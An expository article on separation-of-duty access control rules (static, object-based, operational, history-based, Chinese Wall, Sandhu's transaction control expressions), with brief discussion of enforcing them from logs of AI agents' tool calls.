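# Separation of duty enforced from the history of who did what, and its use with logs of AI agents' actions

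## Separation of duty and the role of past actions

Separation of duty is a rule that no single party may carry out all the steps of a sensitive task. Banks and armies followed it long before anyone put it into software, sometimes calling it the two-man rule. The textbook case is a payment voucher, which Sandhu (1990) describes in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*. A clerk prepares the voucher and assigns it to an account, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the payment, which also debits the account. If three different people take these steps, all three must collude to get a false payment through.

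If one person could handle every step of a purchase, they could invent a supplier, approve the bill and keep the money. When the steps are split among several people, a would-be thief has to find partners, propose a crime to them and trust them to keep quiet. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, argue that this deters fraud because conspirators run a much higher risk of disclosure and capture than a lone thief.

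Separation of duty also catches honest mistakes. A computer can confirm that the figures on a voucher add up, but it usually cannot tell whether the goods arrived. The organisation checks this indirectly by having different people handle different parts of the transaction, so that if one person enters a wrong amount or account, someone else has a chance to notice.

Separation of duty depends on collusion being difficult or risky, and the evidence for that is suggestive at best. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the professional association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more acted together. The difference could arise because controls limit how much one person can steal, or because larger schemes need more people. The sample also includes only detected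 frauds. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. This may be more useful evidence, because a scheme is presumably riskier when more colleagues know about it, although the informants need not have been accomplices.

Some organisations try to make collusion even harder. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. The device produced an authentication code only after two officers had approved the instruction, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team. Managers activated one or two officers from each team every day, so a dishonest officer could not count on having the same partner the next day.

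### Origins in computer security

Saltzer and Schroeder introduced the principle to the computing literature in 1975, when they listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They credited Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. Once different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The principle is about locks, however, and does not address a business task that passes from one person to another.

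David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney supplied that part in 1987. Military security had concentrated on keeping secrets, and Clark and Wilson argued that businesses needed distinct mechanisms to keep their data correct. Their model has two main parts. The first is the well-formed transaction, which means that users can change protected data only by running certified programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. The second is separation of duty among the people who run those programs. To enforce both, the system keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a program and the data items the program may touch for that user, and permits only runs that match a triple. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, computer scientists and security officials met in October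 1987 specifically to discuss the paper.

Under the model, a person who certified a program was not supposed to run it. Simon and Zurko point out that the triples did not include the certifier's identity, so a security administrator had to remember the rule and apply it. The administrator also maintained the triples by hand. This was tedious, so administrators rarely updated them, and the lists of who could do what became static.

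### Users, principals, monitors and agents

Access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which data, distinguishes users from principals. A user is an individual who is accountable for some set of activities in the system. A principal is an authenticated identity under which a person, program or agent acts, and Saltzer and Schroeder define it as the entity to which the system grants authority. One user may have several principals, such as an everyday login and an administrator's login. If Tom prepares a voucher under one login and issues the payment under another, the system records two principals, but the duties are not separated because Tom did both. Duties must therefore be separated between responsible parties, where a responsible party is the person or organisation behind one or more principals.

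A permission is authorisation to perform a particular kind of operation, such as approving vouchers. Most organisations define roles, which correspond roughly to jobs, and give each role the permissions the job needs, rather than granting permissions one by one. In Simon and Zurko's account, a role consists of a group of users, a group of actions and a group of objects. The clerk role in the voucher example would contain Tom and Harry, the actions of preparing and issuing, and the department's vouchers.

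A reference monitor is a component that must approve every access and that the parties it governs cannot bypass or alter. The idea is usually credited to Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force on sharing computers among people with different security clearances. The panel worried about malicious users who could write their own programs. It concluded that security added to an existing system would have little chance of stopping them, so the controls had to be part of the design from the start.

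An action log is the ordered record of requested, allowed, refused and completed actions. In many systems the monitor and the log are largely separate, because the monitor works before an action and an auditor reads the log afterwards. But when a rule depends on past actions, the monitor needs part of the log to decide the next request.

An AI agent is a program built around a language model (a system trained to produce text) that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses each step as it goes. The model itself only produces text, so to change anything outside, it produces a request called a tool call, which names an operation and its inputs, such as "issue payment" and a voucher number. Ordinary software around the model runs the operation and returns the result. An accounts department could have one agent that reads invoices and prepares vouchers, another that approves them and a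 third that issues payments, each acting under its own principal. The software that runs the tool calls would be the obvious place to put a reference monitor and to write the action log.

### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation of duty limits which permissions a party may ever hold. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri define it precisely in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. If a task needs *n* permissions and the organisation wants at least *k* users to take part in it, the static policy requires that no *k* − 1 users together hold all *n* permissions.

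For the voucher, *n* is 3 (prepare, approve, issue) and *k* is also 3, so no two users may hold all the permissions between them. This is very strict. Suppose Tom holds both prepare and issue. Somebody must hold approve for any voucher to be issued, and that person and Tom would together hold all three permissions. So the policy limits each user to the same single step on every voucher, such as preparing for Tom and issuing for Harry.

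The attraction is that the system needs no record of who did what. An administrator gets the permissions right once, checks again whenever they change, and has nothing further to look up when a request arrives. (Even the check can be hard in a large organisation. Li and colleagues prove that it is coNP-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast on every large case, though simple methods do well when *k* is small.)

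In real offices, though, people sometimes do work that belongs to another role. Nash and Poland describe a purchasing department in which clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. When invoices pile up, an idle purchasing officer will enter some of them, and a supervisor may verify a particularly complicated one. But an officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself. Sandhu similarly argues that when a clerk is at lunch or on holiday, a supervisor has to be able to stand in without first asking a security administrator. Sandhu thought letting supervisors act as clerks would be extremely dangerous without a rule to stop them from approving vouchers they had prepared.

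Dynamic separation of duty limits what a party may activate or do at run time, and it fits these offices much better. Under the version Sandhu wants for the voucher, Tom and Harry both hold the permissions to prepare and to issue. Tom may prepare voucher 101 and issue the payment on voucher 102, which Harry prepared, but he may not do both steps on the same voucher. Dynamic rules differ in what they count as a conflict. Clark and Wilson doubted that systems could be required to support this kind of separation.

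### Why current permissions cannot decide the case

Suppose Tom has prepared voucher 101 and Dick has approved it. Tom and Harry then each ask the monitor for permission to issue the payment. The monitor should refuse Tom and allow Harry.

A monitor that checks only current permissions cannot stop a clerk from paying a voucher he prepared while letting another clerk pay it. It decides from three inputs: the requester's permissions, the operation and the object. Suppose Tom and Harry are clerks with identical permissions, and both ask to issue a payment on the same voucher. The only relevant difference between them is that Tom prepared the voucher, which none of the inputs records, so the monitor must give both the same answer. It can either allow both requests, which lets Tom pay his own voucher, or refuse both, which leaves neither clerk able to pay a valid one.

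A list of Clark and Wilson's triples can enforce separation of duty if the system updates it after every step. The triples can name individual data items, so the system could start with a triple allowing Tom to issue the payment on voucher 101 and delete it as soon as he prepares that voucher. Nash and Poland mention a continually updated list of this kind as one way to build the control. Such a list is still a record of past actions in another format, because each change depends on who took the previous step.

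Static rules have their own version of the problem, even though they were supposed to make history unnecessary. Li and colleagues show it with an example about buying goods, where no one should both place an order and authorise the payment for it. Bob starts out with permission to place orders, and he places one. An administrator then takes that permission away and gives him permission to authorise payments. Bob authorises the payment for his own order. Spread over three days, the case looks like this:

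| Day | Permission Bob holds | Holds both permissions? | What Bob does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Place orders | No | Places an order |
| Tuesday | Neither | No | Nothing |
| Wednesday | Authorise payments | No | Authorises payment for Monday's order |

An auditor who inspected Bob's permissions at any moment in those three days would have found nothing wrong, because the static rule held throughout. Bob still did both steps that the organisation wanted to keep apart. An auditor could find the violation only by comparing Monday's action with Wednesday's.

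Li and colleagues suggest two repairs. The administrator can clear all unfinished orders that involve a permission before revoking it, or the system can treat those orders specially, for example by keeping a history for them. Clearing the orders avoids the record-keeping, but it would disrupt a lot of legitimate business every time someone changed jobs. With a history, the rule is no longer purely static, at least while those orders are open.

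A widely used rule called dynamic separation of duty does not solve this either. The American standard for role-based access control uses the term for a constraint that stops a user from having two conflicting roles active in the same session, which is roughly the period between logging in and logging out. Because the constraint carries nothing over from one session to the next, a user can log in under one role, do the first step, log out, then log in under the other role and finish the task. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint really serves a different principle, least privilege, under which each user or program should run with no more authority than the current job needs.

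Bob might change departments once every few years, but software can start and stop an AI agent many times an hour and give it different permissions each time, so the gap that Bob's transfer exposed could be open almost all the time. Logs of agents' tool calls could supply the history that permissions leave out. Whether they make separation of duty enforceable depends on whether the logs are complete and tamper-resistant, whether a monitor can check them before each call with acceptable overhead, and whether the agents they name are really different parties.

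## Object-based, operational and history-based rules compared

Several different rules are called dynamic separation of duty, and one may allow a request that another denies. Simon and Zurko sorted separation-of-duty rules by which aspect of a role an organisation restricts. Static separation restricts who may belong to a role. Simple dynamic separation, their name for the rule against having two conflicting roles active in one session, restricts when a member may start acting in a role. Object-based and history-based separation restrict what an active member may do and to which objects, and a monitor can enforce them only with a record of what each party did earlier. Simon and Zurko also list operational separation among the dynamic rules, but an administrator can check it from permissions alone.

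Let F be the set of actions that make up a task. For a payment voucher, F = {prepare, approve, issue}. Let D(*u*, *o*) be the set of actions that responsible party *u* has already performed on object *o*, under any login. If Tom has prepared voucher 101 and done nothing else to it, D(Tom, 101) = {prepare}. In each rule below, *u* asks to perform action *a* on *o* and already holds the ordinary permission to do so.

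### Object-based separation

Nash and Poland introduced the object-based rule, which lets a user execute a transaction on a data item only if the user is authorised for that type of transaction on the item and has executed no other transaction on it. In their purchasing department example, a supervisor may verify an invoice or authorise its payment, but not both. A data entry clerk may never authorise a payment, even on an invoice he has never touched, because he lacks authorisation for that type of transaction.

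Simon and Zurko define the same rule slightly differently. In their version, no user may act on a target that the user has previously acted upon. They have dropped the word "other", and this changes the rule:

- Simon and Zurko: allow *a* only if D(*u*, *o*) is empty.
- Nash and Poland: allow *a* only if D(*u*, *o*) contains nothing except possibly *a* itself.

Suppose Tom enters an invoice, the supplier then corrects the price, and somebody has to enter it again. Under Nash and Poland's rule Tom can do this himself, because the only thing he has done to the invoice is enter it. Under Simon and Zurko's rule another clerk has to do it.

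The stricter version works badly for anything that people use repeatedly, such as a bank account, because a teller who had taken one deposit into an account could never take another. Simon and Zurko's code for Adage, the toolkit they were building for writing authorisation rules, avoids this problem. Its example of an object-based rule bars a teller from a target only if he has previously performed an auditor's action on it, and bars an auditor only if he has previously performed a teller's action on it. A teller can therefore handle the same account repeatedly and loses only the right to audit it. This rule is looser than either definition, so an organisation that says it uses object-based separation could mean any of the three.

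Under both written definitions, nobody can do two different steps of a task on the same object, so a task with *n* different steps needs *n* different people, and a voucher always needs three.

Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr argue that the standard model of role-based access control cannot express Nash and Poland's rule. They add a history of executed actions to the model, then use temporal logic (a logic with operators for "before" and "after") to specify the order of the steps. Their argument is consistent with the case of Tom and Harry, who had identical permissions but needed different answers.

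### Operational separation

Operational separation comes from Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) of NIST, the US standards institute. It applies to a business function, such as paying a supplier, and the set of operations that function requires. According to Simon and Zurko, the 1995 paper's formal definition requires that no single role contain the permissions for all of those operations. On its own, this would not stop Tom from belonging to two roles that together cover the whole task. The paper's informal description rules this out by assuming that the roles have no members in common.

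Simon and Zurko relax that assumption. They let roles share members as long as the combined actions of those roles leave out at least one action in the task. If P(*u*) is the set of actions *u* is permitted to perform, then P(*u*) must never contain all of F, the set of actions in the task.

This is the static policy of Li and colleagues with *k*, the smallest number of users who must take part, set to 2. Like other static rules, it needs no log, but it would not have stopped Bob from paying for his own order after he changed jobs.

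### History-based separation

Simon and Zurko proposed history-based separation because the object-based and operational rules both forbid actions that organisations may be willing to allow. Object-based separation stops a person from taking a second action on an object even when the combination is harmless. Operational separation stops a person from doing all the steps of a task even when each step is on a different object. Under the history-based rule, a party may hold every permission for the task but may not use them all on the same object. In symbols, the monitor allows *a* only if D(*u*, *o*) ∪ {*a*} does not contain all of F.

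In this example, Tom, Dick and Harry work in a small office where each can do any of the three voucher jobs. Under the object-based and history-based rules, all three can keep all their permissions. Under the operational rule, the administrator first has to take at least one permission away from each of them. Tom loses the permission to approve, and Dick and Harry lose the permission to issue. The table shows which requests in a series each rule would allow, assuming that every step the history-based rule allows has gone ahead.

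| Request | What the requester has already done to that voucher | Object-based | Operational | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom prepares 101 | Nothing | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Dick approves 101 | Nothing | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Tom issues 101 | Prepared it | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Harry prepares 102 | Nothing | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Harry approves 102 | Prepared it | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
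| Harry issues 102 | Prepared and approved it | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dick issues 102 | Nothing | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

The history-based rule lets Tom prepare and issue voucher 101 because Dick approved it, and {prepare, issue} is not all of F. The object-based rule refuses because Tom has already acted on that voucher. When Dick asks to issue voucher 102, the operational rule refuses even though he has never touched it, simply because he no longer holds the permission. (Under the object-based rule, someone other than Harry would have had to approve 102 before Dick could pay it.)

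The row where Harry approves voucher 102 is more worrying. He prepared that voucher himself, and Sandhu thought it extremely dangerous for a supervisor to approve his own voucher. The history-based rule allows it because one step is left for somebody else. But if Dick pays any approved voucher, Harry has controlled the payment from start to finish. The rule treats all the steps alike, although in practice the approval is the step most likely to catch a false voucher.

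An organisation can fix this by replacing F with shorter lists of actions that nobody may combine on one object. If it forbids {prepare, approve} and {approve, issue}, Tom can still prepare and issue voucher 101, but Harry can no longer approve 102. Forbidding {prepare, issue} as well rules out every pair, which gives Nash and Poland's object-based rule. Of these rules, the history-based rule with the full set F is the loosest, since it requires only two people per voucher, and the object-based rule is the strictest. The most sensible policy for vouchers probably lies between them, and choosing it requires someone who understands which combinations of steps would let a person steal.

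### Order and related objects

Simon and Zurko distinguish order-dependent steps, which people must perform in a particular sequence, from order-independent steps, which they may perform in any sequence. Their purchase order example includes both. A member of the creators' team may create an order at any time, but a member of the approvers' team may approve it only if someone else on the creators' team has created it. This condition stops people from approving orders they created. It also stops an approver from making up an order and approving it, since no authorised creator would have created it.

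Simon and Zurko then require two different people to approve the order after it has been created. Either can approve first. The monitor also checks that the approver has not already approved this order. Because an order with only one approval might now pass for a valid one, they add a separate action, shipping the order, which requires one creation and two approvals, all by different people. Any creator or approver may ship the order, including those who have already worked on it. Simon and Zurko see no harm in this, because three people have been involved by then.

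To apply rules like these, the monitor needs D(*u*, *o*) for everyone who has acted on the object, not only for the requester. It has to check that somebody else created an order before letting Dick approve it, and count other people's approvals before letting Tom ship it.

A task often involves several objects, which also complicates object-based rules. A purchase might produce an order, an invoice and a cheque. Suppose Bob creates order 55 and later asks to authorise the cheque that pays for it. He has done nothing to the cheque, so D(Bob, cheque) is empty and even the strictest object-based rule allows the request. Simon and Zurko's definition covers this case because it forbids anyone to perform all the actions of a task on the same target "or collection of targets". The monitor would apply the rule to Bob's pooled actions on the order, the invoice and the cheque.

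This works only if someone has recorded which objects belong together. That is easy when every invoice carries an order number, but harder when a supplier sends one invoice for six orders or an employee splits a large purchase into several small ones. If a link is missing, the monitor treats one purchase as several unrelated objects and allows actions it should refuse.

### The Chinese Wall policy

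The same kind of rule can apply to objects that are not part of any common task. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a rule for analysts at financial firms, who see the confidential plans of the companies they advise. An analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitors. In Britain, the Stock Exchange's requirements for Chinese walls had the authority of law, so a firm that enforced them properly had a defence against certain criminal charges.

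Brewer and Nash group all the files about one company into a company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict of interest class. A user may open a file if they have already accessed its company dataset or have accessed nothing in its conflict of interest class.

Their example has two oil companies, A and B, and one bank. Suppose a new analyst, Anna, may open anything. The monitor then handles her requests as follows:

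1. Anna opens a file on Oil Company A. The monitor allows it, because she has no history.
2. She opens a file on the bank. The monitor allows it, because banks and oil companies are in different classes.
3. She asks for a file on Oil Company B. The monitor refuses, because she has already seen the files of a competitor.
4. She opens another file on Oil Company A, and the monitor allows it.

If Anna had opened Oil Company B's file first, the monitor would have blocked her from Oil Company A's instead. Two analysts with identical permissions can therefore have opposite restrictions, depending on which file each chose to read first.

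Brewer and Nash prove that under this policy a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest conflict class. It may need more, because analysts choose freely which companies' files to open. In their example, five analysts each cover a different car maker, but all five have looked at Oil Company A, so none of them may open the files on Oil Company B.

A rule about reading does not stop information from leaking indirectly. Suppose a second analyst, Ben, covers Oil Company B and the same bank as Anna. If Anna copies something from Oil Company A's files into the bank's files, Ben can read it there, and neither of them has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that a user may write to a company's dataset only if the user cannot read unsanitised information about any other company. (Sanitised information has been disguised so that readers cannot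 identify the company.) Taken literally, this severe rule would stop Anna from writing to either client's files, since she can read both.

Brewer and Nash also insist that the system keep a single history for each human user. If it kept a separate history for each combination of user and program, Anna could open Oil Company A's files in one program and Oil Company B's in another without the monitor detecting a conflict. An organisation would be making a similar mistake if it gave every new run of an AI agent an empty history.

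Researchers have disagreed about whether the policy needs a new kind of model. Brewer and Nash claimed that the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme in which users have clearances and files have classifications, could not correctly represent it. A firm could assign each analyst a safe combination of companies in advance, but then analysts could not choose for themselves. If an analyst fell ill and management wanted a colleague to take over a client, management could not tell from the clearances whether the colleague had already read a competitor's files.

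Sandhu (1992) set out to dispute the claim in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*. According to Simon and Zurko, he let a user's label rise over time in a related paper from the same year, while the labels of principals and running programs stayed fixed. This may well answer the objection to the military model, but a label that changes with what a user has read is itself a record of the user's history.

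### Combining rules and writing them down

Several researchers tried to define the many variants formally. Gligor, Gavrila and Ferraiolo (1998), in *On the formal definition of separation-of-duty policies and their composition*, expressed a wide variety of separation-of-duty properties within one model of role-based access control and worked out how they relate to one another. They wanted to remove the ambiguities of informal definitions, such as those of object-based separation. Ahn and Sandhu, in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, describe the work as a formal version of Simon and Zurko's scheme and note that it leaves out session-based rules and role hierarchies, in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones.

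Gligor and colleagues also studied how such policies combine, using a simple criterion for when this succeeds, and concluded that organisations would need new methods and tools to administer them. If a monitor refuses whatever any one of its rules refuses, adding a rule never lets through a violation that the others would have stopped, but it can make the work impossible. Suppose one rule requires three different people to handle each voucher, and another allows only the two members of a project team to handle that project's vouchers. The office can follow either rule on its own, but with both in force it can never pay those vouchers.

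Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, thought that researchers had made separation of duty look more complicated than it is. To specify a constraint, he argued, an organisation only needs to list the "bad" sets of events, and the monitor only needs to make sure that no bad set ever happens in full. He writes each constraint as three items:

- The scope contains the parties or things to which the constraint applies, such as all users.
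- The constraint set contains the items that must not all go together, such as two permissions.
- The context is static, dynamic or historical, depending on whether the monitor checks the current assignments, the current activity or everything that has happened so far.

For each member of the scope, the constraint produces one bad set, which pairs that member with every item in the constraint set. If the scope is Tom and Dick and the constraint set is {raise cheque 7, issue cheque 7}, one bad set consists of Tom raising the cheque and Tom issuing it, and the other consists of Dick doing both. With U for all users, R for all roles, *r* for a role, *p* for a permission and *o* for an object, the rules discussed so far look like this:

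| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (U, {*r*₁, *r*₂}, static) | No user may belong to both roles |
| (U, {*r*₁, *r*₂}, dynamic) | No user may have both roles active at once |
| (U, {*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃}, static) | No user may hold all three permissions (operational separation) |
| (U, {*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃}, historical) | No user may ever use all three permissions (history-based separation) |
| (U, {*o*₁, *o*₂}, historical) | No user may ever access both objects (Chinese Wall) |
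| (R, {*p*₁, *p*₂}, historical) | Once someone in a role has used one permission, nobody in that role may use the other |

The constraint on roles in the last row is unusual because it restricts people based on what their colleagues have done. In Crampton's example, once a purchase order clerk has raised an order, no clerk in that role may sign for the goods, so two clerks gain nothing by conspiring.

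The notation checks each member of the scope separately, so it cannot express a rule that treats two particular users as one, for example because they are married. Crampton suggests that an extra item in the notation could handle such cases. His enforcement method covers only constraint sets with one or two items, because he wanted to avoid keeping a full history. It can enforce the rule that forbids {prepare, approve} and {approve, issue}, but not the rule that nobody may do all three steps.

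Crampton deliberately left order out of the notation. He argues that an object's life cycle follows from the business rules, which programmers have already built into the application. A financial application is unlikely to let anyone issue a cheque that nobody has raised, so including that rule would only make the constraint harder to write. This argument is convincing for ordinary accounting software but less so for AI agents, which choose their steps as they go. An agent might ask to issue a payment before anyone has approved it, and the request would fail only if the payment software behind the tool, or the monitor in front of it, checked for the approval.

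Crampton offered a fallback in case he was wrong about order. The monitor could treat the constraint set as a list, block every step on it except the next, and unblock each step once someone had completed the one before. He acknowledged that this works only when the steps follow a single fixed sequence. It would not work for a purchase that needs budget and legal approvals in either order.

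## Transaction control expressions

Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, made the order of steps part of the rule, whereas Crampton, fifteen years later, left it to the application. A transaction control expression is a short list that the system attaches to an object. It sets out the steps people may take on the object and the role each step requires. As people take the steps, the system adds their names to the list, which becomes a record of who did what.

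Sandhu refined the idea in his 1990 paper and explained that it comes from paper forms. A paper voucher carries the signatures of everyone who has dealt with it, so the next clerk can see who they were. A database usually keeps the voucher in one place and the record of who changed it in another. Sandhu proposed storing the relevant part of that record with the voucher, which takes little space because a voucher goes through a dozen steps at most.

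### From rule to history

The expression for the voucher has three lines:

```
prepare • clerk;
approve • supervisor;
issue • clerk;
```

The first word on each line is the step, and the second is the role that may take it. The semicolons put the steps in order, so a supervisor cannot approve a voucher until a clerk has prepared it. Sandhu also requires a different person for every step. The notation has no symbol for this because it is the default.

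| At the start | After Tom prepares | After Dick approves | After Harry issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| prepare • clerk | prepare • Tom | prepare • Tom | prepare • Tom |
| approve • supervisor | approve • supervisor | approve • Dick | approve • Dick |
| issue • clerk | issue • clerk | issue • clerk | issue • Harry |

Suppose that after Dick approves the voucher, Tom asks to issue the cheque. Tom is a clerk and issuing is the next step, so he meets both written conditions. But the system finds his name on the voucher's first line and refuses. Harry's name is not on the voucher, so the system lets him issue the cheque.

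Enforcement depends on correctly recording who took each step. On a paper form, a signature shows this. Sandhu wanted computers to record identities with guaranteed correctness, and complained that commercial access control products of the time, such as IBM's RACF, could not.

By default, the expression enforces the strict object-based rule. But the notation has operators that change this default, and Simon and Zurko count some of Sandhu's examples as history-based separation.

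### Votes and role hierarchies

A large cheque might need the approval of three supervisors. If an organisation wrote the approval line three times, the supervisors would have to approve one after another. Ammann and Sandhu (1992), in *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights*, point out that this suits a paper form, which only one person can hold at a time. On a computer, all three can look at the voucher at once. Sandhu therefore puts the required number of votes in front of the step, as in `3: approve • supervisor`, and accepts the votes in any order as long as they come from three different supervisors.

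Votes can also carry weights. In the next expression, a manager's approval counts for two votes and a supervisor's for one:

```
prepare • clerk;
3: approve • manager=2, supervisor=1;
issue • clerk;
```

The cheque can go ahead as soon as it has three votes or more. Kandala and Sandhu (2000), in *Extending the BFA Workflow Authorization Model to Express Weighted Voting*, list the five ways this can happen. Adding the two clerks gives the number of people who handle the voucher in each case:

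| Approvers, in order | Votes | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, supervisor, supervisor | 3 | 5 |
| Supervisor, supervisor, manager | 4 | 5 |
| Supervisor, manager | 3 | 4 |
| Manager, supervisor | 3 | 4 |
| Manager, manager | 4 | 4 |

Weighted votes, like Crampton's list, cannot express the rule that a purchase needs one budget approval and one legal approval in either order. Let a budget officer's vote count for *b*, a lawyer's for *l*, and let the step need *N* votes. One of each must be enough, so *b* + *l* ≥ *N*. Two budget officers or two lawyers must not be enough, so 2*b* < *N* and 2*l* < *N*. Adding these gives *b* + *l* < *N*, which contradicts the first condition, so any weights that accept one of each will also accept two budget officers or two lawyers.

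Weighted votes were hard to express in some later systems, including a more general model by Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri, which states the constraints on a workflow (a set of linked tasks) as a logic program. Kandala and Sandhu translated the rest of Sandhu's notation into this model without much trouble, but found no straightforward way to give roles different weights. They extended the model to allow this, without proving that the original could not.

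Votes can also let people in either of two roles take a step, if the step needs one vote and each role can supply it. For example, `1: prepare • clerk=1, supervisor=1` lets a supervisor stand in for a clerk. Nash and Poland wrote the rule for their purchasing department this way, and remarked that Sandhu did not seem to have thought of it. Sandhu adopted the idea but found it inconvenient, because somebody would have to repeat the exception in every expression that mentioned clerks. He preferred to tell the system once that a supervisor can do whatever a clerk can. With either method, the system still refuses to let Dick approve a voucher as a supervisor if he prepared it as a clerk.

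### Anchors and free steps

Sometimes an organisation wants the same person to take two steps. In Ammann and Sandhu's example, a project leader requests some goods, a clerk prepares the purchase order and a purchasing manager approves it. The project leader then agrees to the final version before a clerk issues it. The default would require a second project leader for the agreement, who might have no idea what the first one wanted. Sandhu's anchor symbol, #, fixes this:

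```
requisition • project-leader #x;
prepare • clerk;
approve • manager;
agree • project-leader #x;
issue • clerk;
```

The x only shows which lines belong together. If the manager had to approve the order twice, both of the manager's lines could carry #y.

Kandala and Sandhu describe a later addition, the free step, which any authorised person may take whatever else they have done to the object. In their example, the approval of a cheque is free. If supervisors can also act as clerks, one supervisor may then prepare a cheque and approve it, which is the combination Sandhu had warned about in 1990. (Their description also lets a supervisor approve a cheque and issue it, but the rules they derive from the description forbid that.)

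None of these operators can express a policy that lets Tom issue a payment he prepared but stops anyone from combining the approval with another step. Anchoring the first and last steps would require Tom to do both. Making the last step free would let Dick issue a payment he had approved.

### Freeing a blocked step

Requiring different people means that work sometimes gets stuck. Suppose Dick prepares a voucher because the clerks are at lunch, then finds that no other supervisor is around to approve it. Meanwhile, two clerks have come back. Sandhu wanted systems to support three ways out:

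1. Dick voids the voucher and a clerk starts a new one. The clerk has to enter the details again, and in a longer task people in other departments might have to repeat a lot of work.
2. A clerk redoes only the last step. The system can undo Dick's version from its recovery log, provided it keeps the necessary information until the next step is final.
3. A clerk takes over the attribution of the last step. The details Dick entered stay as they are, and the clerk's name replaces his in the expression.

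Nash and Poland suggested redoing the step. They compared this to crossing out a signature so that somebody else can sign and take responsibility. They expected staff without this option to break the rules, for example by borrowing passwords. Sandhu thought the comparison was imperfect because redoing a step takes some effort. Replacing only the name is closer to signing again.

Reassigning the attribution is the quickest of the three but probably the weakest control. If Harry puts his name to the voucher without reading it, Dick has in effect prepared and approved it alone. After the reassignment, the expression shows that Harry took responsibility for the step, and only the audit trail shows that Dick entered the details. A monitor working from a plain log of actions would find Dick's entry and refuse his approval, unless the log also recorded the reassignment and the monitor took it into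 account.

### Transient and persistent objects

A voucher comes into existence, goes through a few steps and disappears into an archive. Sandhu calls this a transient object. An account is a persistent object, which may stay open for years with no limit on the number of debits and credits. Its expression needs two more symbols:

```
create • supervisor;
{ debit • clerk + credit • clerk };
close • supervisor;
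```

The braces mean that clerks may repeat what is inside them any number of times, and the plus sign marks a choice each time. Sandhu defines an object as persistent if its expression contains repetition, and as transient otherwise.

The default rule that each step needs a different person cannot work inside the braces, because an account may have hundreds of debits and credits, and an organisation with a few dozen clerks would soon run out of people. So the system leaves the line in braces unchanged however often clerks use it, and fills in names only on the lines for steps that happen once. If Dick creates the account, another supervisor, such as Jerry, has to close it.

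Sandhu protects the debits by not letting anyone debit or credit an account directly. The account changes only as a side effect of a step on a transient object, much as a bookkeeper posts an entry to a ledger along with a reference to the form that authorised it. For a voucher, the system debits the account when a clerk issues the cheque. By then three different people have handled the voucher, so the system doesn't need to look up who made the earlier debits. Even Dick's creation of the account has to follow from a step on some transient object, such as an application form.

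The names on the once-only lines also allow a rule that covers two objects. Suppose Dick has created an account, and Tom later prepares a voucher that draws on it. Sandhu wants the system to stop Dick from approving that voucher. The system can find Dick's name on the first line of the account's expression, although it is not on the voucher. Sandhu states this rule in words and adds no operator for it. The same method would not work for a rule about who had last debited the account, because the account's expression does not keep those names.

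### Translation into an access matrix

Ammann and Sandhu worked out how an access control system could carry out these expressions. They used an access matrix, a standard way to describe who may do what. The matrix has a row for each subject (a user, or anything else that can hold rights) and a column for each subject or object. Each cell lists the rights the subject in that row has over the subject or object in that column. In the version they chose, every subject and object has a fixed type, such as clerk or voucher. Rights change only through commands, which test for rights in certain cells and, if the tests succeed, add or delete rights.

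Each step of the expression becomes two commands, one to begin the step and one to complete it. While Tom is preparing the voucher, his cell contains the right *prepare*. When he finishes, the system replaces it with *prepare′*, which means that he has done it. The voucher has a row of its own as well as a column, and the cell where they meet shows which step has just finished. The cells change as follows:

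| Command | Tom's cell | Dick's cell | Harry's cell | Voucher's own cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom begins preparing | *prepare* | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Tom completes preparing | *prepare′* | Empty | Empty | *prepare′* |
| Dick begins approving | *prepare′* | *approve* | Empty | Empty |
| Dick completes approving | *prepare′* | *approve′* | Empty | *approve′* |
| Harry begins issuing | *prepare′* | *approve′* | *issue* | Empty |
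| Harry completes issuing | *prepare′* | *approve′* | *issue′* | *issue′* |

Now suppose Tom asks to issue the cheque just before Harry does. If *C* is the clerk who asks and *V* is the voucher, the command to begin issuing has two conditions:

*approve′* ∈ [*V*, *V*] and *prepare′* ∉ [*C*, *V*]

The first condition is that the voucher has been approved, and the second is that this clerk did not prepare it. Tom fails the second because *prepare′* is still in his cell. Harry's cell is empty, so he passes both.

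These commands rely on each person having a single role. If supervisors could also act as clerks, the command to begin approving would need a similar test to check that the supervisor had not prepared the voucher.

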